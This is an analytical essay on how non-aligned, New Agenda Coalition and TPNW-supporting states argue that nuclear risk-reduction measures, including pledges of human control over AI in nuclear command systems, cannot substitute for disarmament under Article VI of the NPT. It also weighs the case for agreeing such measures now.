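# Risk reduction, AI and disarmament in the NPT: the objection of non-aligned and TPNW-supporting states

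## The NPT bargain, the groups of states and the meaning of risk reduction

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is the main international agreement on which states may have nuclear weapons and what those states owe the rest. It has 191 parties (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025, *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*). Many parties without nuclear weapons want the risk of nuclear use lowered, and several have asked for human control over artificial intelligence (AI) in the systems that command nuclear forces. But they object to any suggestion that such measures can replace disarmament, which they regard as the unfulfilled half of an exchange made in 1968.

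### The exchange and Article VI

The NPT divides its parties into nuclear-weapon States and non-nuclear-weapon States. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon State as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to the treaty text on the UN disarmament office's (UNODA) page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States meet this definition, and every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon State.

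Non-nuclear-weapon States undertake in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Article IV affirms the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI deals with existing arsenals. Diplomats call this arrangement the "grand bargain". In *Intervención del Subsecretario para Asuntos Multilaterales y Derechos Humanos*, Mexico's opening speech to the 2026 Review Conference, Ochoa Martínez (2026) described it in just these terms: most states renounce the weapons, the possessors commit to disarm, and everyone keeps the right to nuclear energy.

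Of the two main promises, Article II is the more precise. It is a flat prohibition, and inspectors can check for breaches. Under Article VI, each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" concerning the "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date" and "nuclear disarmament", and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The article sets no deadline for disarmament, puts no ceiling on warheads and creates no body to judge compliance. It binds all parties, not only the five with nuclear weapons.

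Lawyers disagree about how much this demands. The legal study *The Meaning of Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* starts from the premise that the obligation's nature and exact scope are uncertain. Non-nuclear-weapon States tend to favour the strict reading of the International Court of Justice, which found unanimously in 1996 that states must both pursue disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, invoked that finding at the latest Review Conference in its *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026).

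Three later conferences added to the bargain:

- **1995.** The parties extended the treaty indefinitely. Its first term was 25 years, and some non-nuclear-weapon States resisted a permanent extension without assurances on disarmament. As the think tank BASIC (2026) recounts, the parties settled the matter with a package of three decisions and a resolution on the Middle East.
- **2000.** The parties agreed 13 practical steps towards carrying out Article VI, among them an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon States to eliminate their arsenals totally.
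- **2010.** The parties agreed a 64-point action plan on disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. They could not agree on a review of how well everyone had kept earlier promises, as NTI's *The NPT Review Process*, a tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes, so the plan looks only forward.

The 1995 decision to extend the NPT indefinitely matters most for the later dispute. Dissatisfied members of a treaty that needs renewal can use the renewal as leverage, and the non-nuclear-weapon States gave that leverage up. They now rely instead on the commitments made in 1995, 2000 and 2010, which is why their speeches refer to those years so often. No Review Conference since 2010 has agreed on a substantive outcome.

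### Consensus and the afterlife of drafts

Review Conferences normally meet every five years, and a Preparatory Committee meets in the years before each one. The draft rules for 2026, which appear in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), call for "every effort" to reach consensus on matters of substance but allow a vote if that fails. The President first defers the vote for 48 hours and tries again to reach consensus. After that, a decision needs a two-thirds majority of those voting, which must include a majority of the states taking part.

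In practice presidents look for a text to which nobody objects. The 2015 conference adopted only the procedural part of its report and recorded that it could not agree on the rest (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The President in 2026, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, told reporters that he "did not put the document forward" because he had realised there was no consensus (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Presidents probably avoid a vote because, although two-thirds of the parties could easily outvote the five nuclear-weapon States, the result would be a list of commitments for governments that had just rejected them.

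This practice lets any party block the entire document. A state that dislikes one paragraph on a regional conflict can block forty others on unrelated subjects, including any on AI. The practice also pushes presidents towards shorter and vaguer texts. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the first draft in 2026 ran to 13 pages and the fifth and last to eight.

Diplomats and analysts go on using a draft after it fails, even though it binds nobody. Schiff and Ashtakala (2026), in *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, cited the unadopted 2022 draft more than three years later as evidence of how the parties were discussing new technology. VCDNP's *NPT Regime*, a reading list from a training centre in Vienna, places the same draft beside the texts that conferences did adopt. A draft records what a conference president thought nearly everyone could accept, and it gives the next negotiators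 a starting point. If a condition drops out of the draft, the states that wanted it have to win it again.

Governments therefore dispute the wording of texts with even less standing than a failed final document. During the 2024 Preparatory Committee, the non-aligned group welcomed some points in a draft factual summary and regretted the omission of others. According to a United Nations record of the meeting, the group argued that it was the largest grouping of NPT parties and that a balanced summary had to take its positions into account. The chair's final version, issued in Chinese as the United Nations' *主席的总结* (2024), opens with a warning that it is neither agreed language nor a reflection of consensus.

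### The groups and their overlaps

States that wanted to stay out of the Cold War blocs founded the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) in 1961. *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, a profile that NTI stopped updating in April 2026, lists 121 members. They include India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have nuclear weapons, but at NPT meetings only the members that are parties to the treaty speak as the group. NAM has no permanent secretariat and decides by consensus. Its statements therefore represent what a very mixed membership can jointly accept, and individual members may want more or less than the group asks for.

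The New Agenda Coalition (NAC) is far smaller. Eight foreign ministers founded it in June 1998 with a call for an unequivocal commitment to nuclear disarmament, according to NTI's *New Agenda Coalition*. A version of that phrase entered the agreed NPT text two years later. Slovenia and Sweden have since left, leaving Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa.

The third group of states supports the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which has been in force since January 2021. It bans the development, testing, possession, use and threat of use of nuclear weapons, with no exception for the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. On 30 November 2026 it had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a republished UN News report. No nuclear-armed state has joined. At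 their first review conference, which closed on 4 December 2026, the parties challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* counts 71% of all states as supportive of the treaty, including some that have neither signed nor ratified it.

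These groups overlap only partly. Egypt belongs to NAM and the NAC. It voted to adopt the TPNW in 2017 but has not joined it, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Egypt*. South Africa belongs to NAM, the NAC and the TPNW, and presided over the TPNW's review conference. *Brazil*, a profile by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), reports that Brazil signed the TPNW on the day it opened for signature. In 2024 Brazil had still not ratified it. Mexico belongs to the NAC and the TPNW but not to NAM.

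Mexico also belongs to the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, whose twelve members submitted *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026). Seven of the twelve (Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland and Türkiye) are allies of the United States that rely on its nuclear weapons for protection. Four others (Chile, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines) are parties to the TPNW. The twelfth, the United Arab Emirates, is a NAM member outside the TPNW.

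The table covers ten states and draws on the membership lists above and NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW)*, which names 73 of the parties.

| State | NAM | NAC | TPNW party | Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| South Africa | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mexico | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ireland | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| New Zealand | No | Yes | Yes | No |
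| Brazil | No | Yes | Signed; not ratified as of 2024 | No |
| Nigeria | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Iran | Yes | No | No | No |
| Austria | No | No | Yes | No |
| Japan | No | No | No | Yes |

The groups have different members, so a NAM position does not commit Mexico or Ireland, and a TPNW declaration does not commit Egypt or Iran. Some allies of nuclear-weapon States partly agree with these groups. The Initiative's paper, whose sponsors include Japan and Germany, also describes risk reduction as no substitute for disarmament.

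### Risk reduction

Risk reduction means measures that make the use of nuclear weapons less likely while those weapons still exist. The Initiative's paper lists eleven kinds.

Crisis communication lines let one government ask another what is happening before it assumes the worst. De-alerting takes weapons off high readiness, so that a launch takes hours or days to prepare and there is time to discover a false alarm. Notification agreements require states to announce events such as missile tests in advance, so that foreign radar crews do not mistake them for attacks. The fourth kind of measure, which includes limits on military AI, aims to limit the vulnerabilities that cyber capabilities and "potentially disruptive new technologies" create.

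The same list includes greater transparency about arsenals and promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. The label is therefore broad, and some of the measures it covers are close to disarmament. The New Agenda Coalition (2026) asked the latest Review Conference to support taking weapons off high alert and removing non-strategic weapons from the sites where they are deployed, and called both interim steps. Either step would change how a state holds its arsenal, and a later agreement could build on that change, but neither requires a state to dismantle any warheads.

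### AI in nuclear command and the human-control pledge

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, inform decisions on nuclear use and transmit orders. States could use AI at several points in NC3, and the dangers differ at each.

In early warning, the first stage, satellites and radars collect signals, and software can help decide whether a flash or a track is a missile. A good classifier might detect a real launch sooner, but it might also fail on an event unlike its training data, and there have been no nuclear missile attacks to train it on. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Much of the worry about AI in early warning is that a person in his position might no longer have the time or the confidence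 to overrule the system.

In intelligence analysis, AI can combine satellite images, intercepted messages and troop movements into an estimate of what an adversary intends. An error could make an exercise look like preparation for war. Decision-support software goes further by proposing options to a leader or predicting how the other side will respond to each. A leader with ten minutes to decide may rely heavily on the option the software ranks first. AI could also help to route and authenticate launch orders or, in the extreme case, a state could let an automated system issue them.

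Outsiders cannot easily establish how far states have integrated AI into NC3. Schiff and Ashtakala write that the United States, Russia and China have already integrated elements of a set of military technologies that includes AI-enhanced NC3 and hypersonic delivery systems, but they do not distinguish between the two.

Human control is the requirement that people, not automated systems, make the decisions on using nuclear weapons. A pledge limited to the final decision would rule out an automated launch order but would not cover earlier stages such as warning and analysis. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still act on false information that software had assembled. In 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement called for "full and effective human control over these weapons pending their total elimination". The New Agenda Coalition wanted nuclear-weapon States that have put AI into NC3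 to "ensure human control and oversight over these systems". The second wording refers to the command systems, so it gives a clearer basis for asking about warning and analysis as well as launch.

Under either formula, the pledge is risk reduction. It governs how a state runs its arsenal and presupposes that the arsenal exists. All five nuclear-weapon States could adopt and fully honour it without dismantling any of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, and they could even build more. Ochoa Martínez made the same distinction when he set out Mexico's four priorities. He put human control over the weapons "for as long as these weapons exist" under the second, together with crisis communication, and the disarmament that Article VI requires under the third.

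The distinction between risk reduction and disarmament is harder to maintain at the conference itself. The 2026 agenda assigned Article VI to Main Committee I, which handles disarmament, and the Initiative's paper also places risk reduction under the disarmament pillar. Delegates therefore have to fit a paragraph on AI in NC3 and a paragraph on cutting arsenals into the same few pages of a draft, and a nuclear-weapon State can present the AI paragraph as progress in a chapter meant for arsenal cuts.

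## The objecting states' case that risk reduction cannot replace disarmament

The non-aligned states, the New Agenda Coalition and the TPNW parties refuse to accept risk reduction in place of disarmament for several reasons. Their legal argument is that a state which holds its weapons more safely has still not done what Article VI requires. They also argue that nobody can manage the risk of nuclear use for ever, that talk of "responsible" possession makes the weapons acceptable, and that disarmament need not wait for better security conditions. Finally, they argue that risk reduction takes effort and credit that should go to disarmament. A government can accept some of these claims without the others. For example, it might agree about Article VI but think that careful management could keep the risk low indefinitely.

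The New Agenda Coalition makes the most detailed version of the case in *Failure by the nuclear-weapon States to progress their nuclear disarmament obligations* (2024), a five-page working paper that New Zealand submitted on its behalf to the 2024 Preparatory Committee in Geneva. The coalition states four of the claims outright and at most implies displacement. In the paper's full title, it blames the lack of disarmament for "unprecedented levels of nuclear risk", so it treats disarmament as the main way to reduce risk.

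### The legal claim

Paragraph 3 of the working paper begins with the obligation to negotiate on disarmament and then considers no first use, a promise never to use nuclear weapons first and one of the strongest restraints on a nuclear arsenal. The coalition calls such commitments "welcome" but "not a substitute" for prohibition and total elimination, because they leave open situations in which a state might use the weapons. A government with a no-first-use policy could still retaliate, drop the policy during a war, or launch on a false warning in the belief that it was retaliating. If no first use does not satisfy Article VI, a promise of human control over AI cannot satisfy it either, since that promise leaves a government free to use the weapons first.

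In April 2025, the Non-Aligned Movement said that confidence-building and risk-reduction measures "should not be a substitute for the total ..." (*Statement by the Representative of the Republic of Indonesia*, 2025). Indonesia delivered the statement in the UN Disarmament Commission, where all UN members discuss disarmament and make recommendations. This was not an NPT meeting, so Indonesia spoke for the entire movement, including nuclear-armed India and Pakistan. Both could easily endorse the sentence on risk reduction, because the movement directed the demands around it at the five nuclear-weapon States.

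The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties, made up of the movement's NPT members, had already made this argument more precisely in *Security assurances against the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons* (2023). The Group accepted that deploying fewer weapons and lowering their readiness "may contribute to risk reduction", but said that these steps "cannot substitute for irreversible cuts". Reversibility is a useful test because a government can put its missiles back on alert within hours or days, whereas replacing dismantled warheads and missiles takes much longer and is harder to hide.

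TPNW parties went further and alleged a breach of Article VI. Their *Revised draft declaration of the second Meeting of States Parties* (2023), dated the day the meeting closed, called the lack of progress "unquestionably" a failure to meet the article's legal obligations. That is too strong, given how unsettled the article's scope is. A nuclear-weapon State could reply that it is willing to negotiate but has no willing partner. The narrower claim that risk reduction does not fulfil Article VI does not depend on proving a breach. The article requires negotiations on disarmament, and setting up a hotline does not meet that requirement. However, Article VI also covers the end of the arms race, so a risk-reduction agreement that capped arsenals or stopped new types of weapon would count towards that part of it.

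Both groups also argue that the non-nuclear-weapon States did not accept the five arsenals when they made the NPT permanent in 1995. The New Agenda Coalition denies that the treaty was meant to create a "permanent entitlement" to nuclear weapons. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties says that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession. On this view, a programme to make possession safe without any plan to end it contradicts the treaty, however well the programme works.

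### The permanence claim

The coalition's main argument about risk itself, in paragraph 8 of the working paper, is that claims to be able to manage nuclear risks permanently "are illusory" because nobody has the necessary control over the many variables involved. Ten supporting points follow.

The coalition argues that people estimate probabilities badly in complex systems and for events with very large consequences. It adds that most assessments of nuclear use have considered a first or single use and ignored escalation. The coalition also cites false alarms of nuclear attack, recorded safety incidents, and accident causation theory, which holds that complex systems will suffer both major and minor accidents over time. It recalls occasions when nuclear-weapon States misread each other's intentions and narrowly avoided a nuclear exchange.

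The paper mentions AI twice. Paragraph 1 lists it with outer space and cyberspace among "unpredictable new strategic factors" that could make nuclear use more likely. Paragraph 8 adds that these technologies could increase risk "in unexpected ways" by making deterrence calculations more complex. Deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by threatening a response, and it requires each side to estimate what the other can detect, destroy and survive. If one government suspects that its rival's AI can now find its mobile missiles, it may disperse them or put them on higher alert, and the rival then has to interpret that move. Both sides face more danger even if no automated system has authority to launch.

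The coalition was therefore using AI as evidence that nobody can keep the risk under control. None of the recommendations in the 2024 paper deals specifically with AI, and the coalition did not ask for human control over AI in command systems until two years later.

The coalition takes the record of accidents and false alarms as proof of fallibility. Someone more confident in deterrence could credit the safeguards, since none of these events led to a nuclear explosion in war. The record alone cannot settle how much of that outcome was luck.

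In its opening statement to the same 2024 meeting, the New Agenda Coalition itself asked how anyone can measure nuclear risks and called calculations of probability "exceptionally difficult", partly because nuclear planning is secret. This doubt also weakens the heading in its own working paper that nuclear dangers are "unprecedently high", since comparing dangers over time requires some way to measure them. The coalition puts more weight on consequences. It defines risk as probability multiplied by consequence, and warns that a nuclear war could cause tens of millions of immediate casualties and billions of indirect deaths. Consequences on that scale make even a small probability serious, but they also make any reduction in it very valuable.

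An illustrative calculation, using assumed rather than estimated yearly figures, helps to test the permanence claim. Suppose the chance of nuclear use is the same every year, *p*, and that the years are independent. The chance of at least one use in *n* years is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Assumed yearly chance | Chance over 50 years | Chance over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 0.5% | 22.2% | 39.4% |

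In this example, halving the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% lowers the 50-year risk by about 17 percentage points. That is a large reduction, but the risk continues to accumulate. After a century at 0.5% a year, the total risk is roughly the same as after 50 years at 1%.

This supports the coalition only if the yearly risk eventually stops falling. If the risk instead started at 1% and halved every decade without end, the total chance of nuclear use would never exceed about 18%, however long the weapons existed. To defend the permanence claim, the coalition therefore needs a reason to think that the yearly risk has a floor above zero, or that it will rise again after it has fallen.

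The coalition's point about AI is one such reason. If new technologies keep creating dangers that older agreements do not cover, governments have to keep reducing risk just to stop it from rising. A second reason is deterrence, which the coalition describes as "posited on the very existence of nuclear risk". A threat deters only if others believe the government might carry it out, so a state that relies on deterrence cannot want the risk to be zero. TPNW parties used almost the same words in their March 2025 declaration, which the Arms Control Association quotes.

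The deterrence argument is good but incomplete. Deterrence requires a real chance that a state would use its weapons *if* attacked. The overall chance of nuclear use also depends on how often such attacks and crises occur, and these could keep becoming rarer while the threat of retaliation remained credible. The AI argument is stronger because it relies only on continued technical change, though it does not show that each new technology will add more risk than it removes.

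The calculation also does not show whether governments can achieve disarmament or how dangerous the process would be. A disarmed world would have its own risks, such as a race to rebuild the weapons during a crisis. Justifying elimination on grounds of risk alone would require comparing these dangers with the danger of keeping the weapons.

### The legitimacy claim

In paragraph 9 the New Agenda Coalition rejects any distinction between "so-called 'responsible' and 'irresponsible'" possession or behaviour. It reasons that deterrence always rests on a threat to use nuclear weapons, whichever government makes it. The paragraph is probably a reply to the paper on responsible practices that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to the 2022 Review Conference. In their 2023 text, the TPNW States Parties also rejected "any notion of so-called 'responsible' behavior" with nuclear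 weapons.

This claim applies directly to AI pledges. A government that promises human control presents itself as a careful owner of nuclear weapons, so other governments may come to judge it by how well it manages its arsenal and ask less often when it will give the arsenal up. This is a prediction about attitudes, and neither group offers evidence that earlier pledges had this effect.

The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT takes a harder line. It holds that "mere possession" of nuclear weapons is inconsistent with the principles of international humanitarian law, and cites the 1996 opinion of the International Court of Justice. The court found that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But it could not decide whether this would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake, so the group's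 position goes beyond the opinion.

The coalition's rejection of the word "responsible" is a little awkward given its own recommendations. It calls nuclear threats "irresponsible and deplorable", and it asks possessors to lower alert levels and adopt no-first-use policies. These requests assume that some ways of holding nuclear weapons are more dangerous than others. The position is still consistent if the coalition means that safer conduct does not give states a right to possess nuclear weapons. But governments like to receive credit for restraint, and a coalition that refuses to give any has less to offer them in return.

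### The sequence claim

In paragraph 4, the coalition rejects the argument, often made by nuclear-weapon States and their allies, that disarmament has to wait until international security improves. It argues that arms control and disarmament can themselves improve security and matter most "in times of crisis". Its recommendations include a commitment to multilateral negotiations, on the ground that negotiating could rebuild trust. The coalition also urges nuclear-weapon States to "firewall" disarmament and arms control from their other disputes, where possible, so that a disagreement over a war or a trade sanction does not end the talks.

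The New Agenda Coalition added in its 2024 opening statement that the security situation becomes more dangerous the longer these states cite it as a reason for delay. The Non-Aligned Movement said in 2025 that disarmament should not be conditional on non-proliferation efforts or "so-called strategic stability".

History partly supports the claim. Governments concluded the NPT in 1968, during the Vietnam War. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1981, when relations were poor. But the Soviet delegation walked out in 1983, and the two sides did not sign the treaty eliminating those missiles until 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. Negotiations can evidently begin in bad conditions and may help to improve them. It is much less clear whether deep cuts can come before any improvement, and the coalition overstates the evidence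 when it appeals to what history "has proven".

Governments often present risk reduction measures as what they can do while conditions are bad. If disarmament talks are also possible in bad conditions, agreeing on a hotline or an AI pledge is no reason to postpone them.

### The displacement claim

The claim that risk reduction displaces disarmament in NPT discussions is the hardest to document. In 2024, the coalition came closest to making it when it remarked in its opening statement that recent NPT meetings had devoted "much discussion" to risk reduction. It then asked how risk could fall to a "safe" level when preparation for nuclear use is part of nuclear doctrine. The coalition was criticizing the approach, but it did not say that the discussion came at the expense of disarmament.

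*NPT News in Review* (2026), published by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), provides some indirect evidence. It reports that on the last day of the 2024 meeting, some delegations objected that the revised summary gave undue emphasis to positions that undermine disarmament, while the nuclear-armed states seemed content with it. However, WILPF campaigns for nuclear abolition, and its account does not identify risk reduction as one of those positions. The 2026 negotiations are also ambiguous. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, the fourth draft kept strategic risk reduction while the disarmament section changed most, but it also kept references to Article VI.

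Showing that risk reduction diverts effort from disarmament would require evidence that disarmament would have advanced further if diplomats had spent less time on risk reduction. Hostility between the nuclear-weapon States is an obvious alternative explanation for the lack of progress. Governments that cannot agree to cut their arsenals may turn to risk reduction because they cannot agree on anything more ambitious. It is more plausible that states get credit for risk reduction in place of disarmament, because the two subjects share a chapter of the final document.

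### What these states ask for in the meantime

The three groups still accept interim measures. In paragraph 10 the New Agenda Coalition calls for "concrete measures to lower the risk of nuclear weapons use" and wants immediate action from every state that relies on such weapons, including allies under another state's protection. It also asks nuclear-weapon States to declassify their records of "close calls" so that others can study how the weapons were nearly used.

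TPNW parties took a similar position at their first meeting, in Vienna. They pledged to support "interim measures to reduce the risk of use" in the TPNW States Parties' *Draft Vienna Declaration of the 1st Meeting of States Parties* (2022). They adopted the declaration on 23 June 2022, according to Reaching Critical Will's *States parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2022). The table compares what the groups have said about three common proposals. Security assurances are promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none.

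| Measure | New Agenda Coalition, 2024 | Non-aligned NPT parties, 2023 | TPNW parties, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first use | Suggests it as one form of restraint | Want all use and threats of use removed from military doctrines | Insist that nuclear-armed states never use or threaten to use the weapons |
| Security assurances | Want them for all states without nuclear weapons, in all circumstances | Want a legally binding and unconditional commitment | Support strengthening them |
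| Lower alert | Want Russia and the United States to take weapons off high alert at once | Accept that it may reduce risk | Express concern that many weapons are on high alert |

The non-aligned parties want more on security assurances and first use than the nuclear-weapon States have offered, and they describe the five's existing promises as "limited, conditional and insufficient". The objecting states therefore want risk reduction measures, but only for the period before elimination and without reducing what Article VI requires. The coalition writes that no first use and lower alert "complement" disarmament steps and do not substitute for them.

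The Vienna text makes the boundary between risk reduction and disarmament less sharp, because in it TPNW parties listed interim risk reduction among measures that "can effectively contribute to nuclear disarmament". A nuclear-weapon State could quote that phrase when it reports an AI pledge as progress under Article VI. The parties would presumably answer that a measure can contribute to disarmament without fulfilling the Article VI obligation.

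The TPNW States Parties' position on AI became more specific over time. In 2023 they referred only to "emerging technologies" that might undermine their treaty. Their first Review Conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The parties declared that deterrence policies "create unacceptable nuclear risks and undermine nuclear disarmament", as *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* reports. They also warned that AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems could raise the risks, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel.

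The governments most firmly opposed to nuclear weapons asked for a safeguard that applies only while the weapons exist. Another 46 states attended as observers. The parties addressed the request to the nine nuclear-armed states, none of which attended.

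## The case for agreeing risk reduction and AI measures now

Dismantling the world's nuclear weapons would take years even if every government agreed to it now. The United States and the Soviet Union needed three years to destroy the 2,692 missiles banned by their 1987 treaty, which covered only one class of weapon. Supporters of early risk reduction base their case on this delay. However long it lasts, a hotline or a slower launch procedure can lower the chance of a mistaken launch.

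AI is another reason to act quickly. Once a military has trained its crews on warning software and shortened its timetables to match, an agreement would have to undo those choices, which is harder than preventing them. Schiff and Ashtakala made the general case for NPT engagement with new technology in January 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) favours small steps on AI and nuclear weapons, arguing that "easily achievable" near-term goals can have an immediate effect and keep the discussion going.

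Governments that share this view disagree about how risk reduction relates to disarmament. Many non-nuclear-weapon States see it as a part of disarmament that can begin at once. France, the United Kingdom and the United States see it as the duty of a responsible possessor until security conditions permit the elimination of nuclear weapons.

### The Stockholm Initiative's package

In 2019, Sweden brought together a group of non-nuclear-weapon States called the Stockholm Initiative. Its working paper for the August 2022 Review Conference, *A nuclear risk reduction package*, is the fullest proposal from the non-nuclear side. The sponsors pointed out that Action 5 of the 2010 action plan already lists reducing the risk of accidental use alongside cuts in the global stockpile, and concluded that risk reduction "is part of nuclear disarmament and can further advance it".

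This is a good answer to the charge that risk reduction is a substitute for disarmament, because it treats risk reduction as something the nuclear-weapon States are already obliged to do under a disarmament plan. But like the TPNW parties' Vienna declaration, it allows a government to report a new hotline as disarmament.

Under the package, the conference would first make a political declaration reaffirming the "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate arsenals and calling risk reduction a necessary interim measure. The five nuclear-weapon States would then take up specific measures, perhaps in a working group. These included hotlines, joint data centres, lower readiness, legally binding security assurances and a commitment not to develop or deploy certain categories of weapon. Several of these overlap with what the New Agenda Coalition and the non-aligned parties want. The sponsors also asked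 the five to include non-nuclear-weapon States in the dialogue.

The last part was a process for continuing to discuss the subject after the conference. Risk reduction would become a standing item in the disarmament section of every preparatory meeting. Co-facilitators from nuclear and non-nuclear states would run discussions between sessions and report to the next Review Conference, and the UN might set up an expert group.

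On AI, the Initiative asked only for talks and research. It wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to discuss how to keep AI, machine learning and cyber capabilities from creating new nuclear risks or worsening old ones. It also wanted them to consider how some technologies might make nuclear use less likely, for example better sensors that could expose a false alarm. The sponsors did not ask for human control. The standing item was probably the most useful proposal for AI, since the technology changes too much between Review Conferences for a single paragraph every five years to be enough.

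Thirty-one states supported the paper. Sixteen of them, including Germany, Japan and Norway, relied on American nuclear weapons for their defence. Seven were parties to the TPNW: Bolivia, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Palau, the Philippines, Thailand and Uruguay. Six belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, including Bolivia and Indonesia. Indonesia later delivered the movement's 2025 statement that risk reduction should not be a substitute for elimination. Indonesia evidently saw no conflict between that condition and supporting a detailed programme of risk reduction.

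### What the nuclear-weapon States offer

Three days before the same conference opened, France, the United Kingdom and the United States issued their own working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). They call themselves "responsible custodians of nuclear weapons", the kind of language the New Agenda Coalition rejects, and promise to work for "conditions that would allow for" the weapons' "ultimate elimination".

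Supporters argue that a government that fears attack is unlikely to give up the weapons it believes prevent one, and that it will not trust a rival to disarm if the two cannot even talk during a crisis. In their view, risk reduction helps with both problems because it makes war less likely now and gives hostile governments some practice in keeping small agreements before they attempt large ones. The UK government told NPT parties in 2025 that the review cycle was taking place in "an ever more unstable world", and that a responsible government's first duty is its citizens' safety.

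The weakness of this reasoning is that the nuclear-weapon States help create the conditions they are waiting for, and each decides for itself when those conditions are met. A state could therefore carry out every practice in the paper for fifty years and still judge the world too dangerous for disarmament.

The three governments accept that risk reduction "does not replace disarmament obligations" and call it a complementary and necessary step. They also support the nuclear test ban treaty, talks on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, and formal, reciprocal and verifiable arms control. They offered to work with others on risk-reduction measures that the Review Conference could endorse.

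One of these measures is the pledge on AI, although the paper does not use the term. The three governments promise to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the pledge covers warning and analysis as well as the launch order. The United States repeated the commitment in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. SIPRI (2025) found that efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons have centred on the idea of keeping a "human in the loop".

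The pledge requires little of the three governments. They introduce it as "consistent with long-standing policy", each of them decides which actions are "critical", and the paper provides no way to check compliance. Supporters can use this to argue for acting now, since other nuclear-armed states could make the same promise without giving up any military advantage. But a promise to continue existing practice does little to reduce today's risk. It is valuable mostly because a later government would find it awkward to change course.

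Russia and China did not join the paper, and Russia could hardly have joined a text whose opening paragraph condemns its "reckless nuclear actions". Wan recounts in *Wither Nuclear Risk Reduction?* that all five leaders had issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war that January, but Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The Western governments made the human-control pledge harder to turn into a common position of the five by tying it to criticism of Russia.

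China's preferred measure is no first use, which it has promised since 1964 and wants the other four nuclear-weapon states to adopt. It has also accepted human control in principle. In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has been less willing to put the idea into an NPT text. In 2026 it called a reference to human control unnecessary, according to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026). That objection makes agreement among the five harder than expected for a pledge that would require so little of them, though it does not show that Russia wants automated launch.

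### What "in no way a substitute" leaves open

In March 2026 the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative proposed that the Review Conference call on nuclear-weapon States to agree and carry out risk-reduction measures "while affirming that such efforts are in no way a substitute for nuclear disarmament". Seven American allies and four TPNW parties endorsed this wording, which directly follows a demand for concrete measures and targets for further cuts. The nuclear-weapon States would report on both to the Preparatory Committee in 2028, and the 2030 Review Conference would assess progress. The Initiative's list of risk-reduction measures covers new technologies but does not name AI.

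The UN General Assembly used nearly the same formula in resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, affirming that risk-reduction measures "are not a substitute for nuclear disarmament". The three Western nuclear powers also accept that risk reduction does not replace their obligations, and hardly anyone openly argues that it does. The phrase is easy to accept because it does not settle when disarmament is due. A government can agree that a hotline does not replace disarmament and still maintain that it is too early to disarm.

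Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND) is a discussion forum that the United States launched in 2019. The German and Finnish co-chairs of its group on risk reduction used a more demanding formula, writing that risk reduction is "neither a substitute nor a prerequisite for nuclear disarmament". A government that accepted the second part could not make disarmament wait until risks had fallen. The co-chairs warned, however, that their text did not reflect a consensus. Neither the Western powers' 2022 paper nor the passage in the 2026 proposal rules out treating risk reduction as a prerequisite. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, reports that NPT parties tend to accept both parts of the co-chairs' wording but finds a "mismatch between words and actions".

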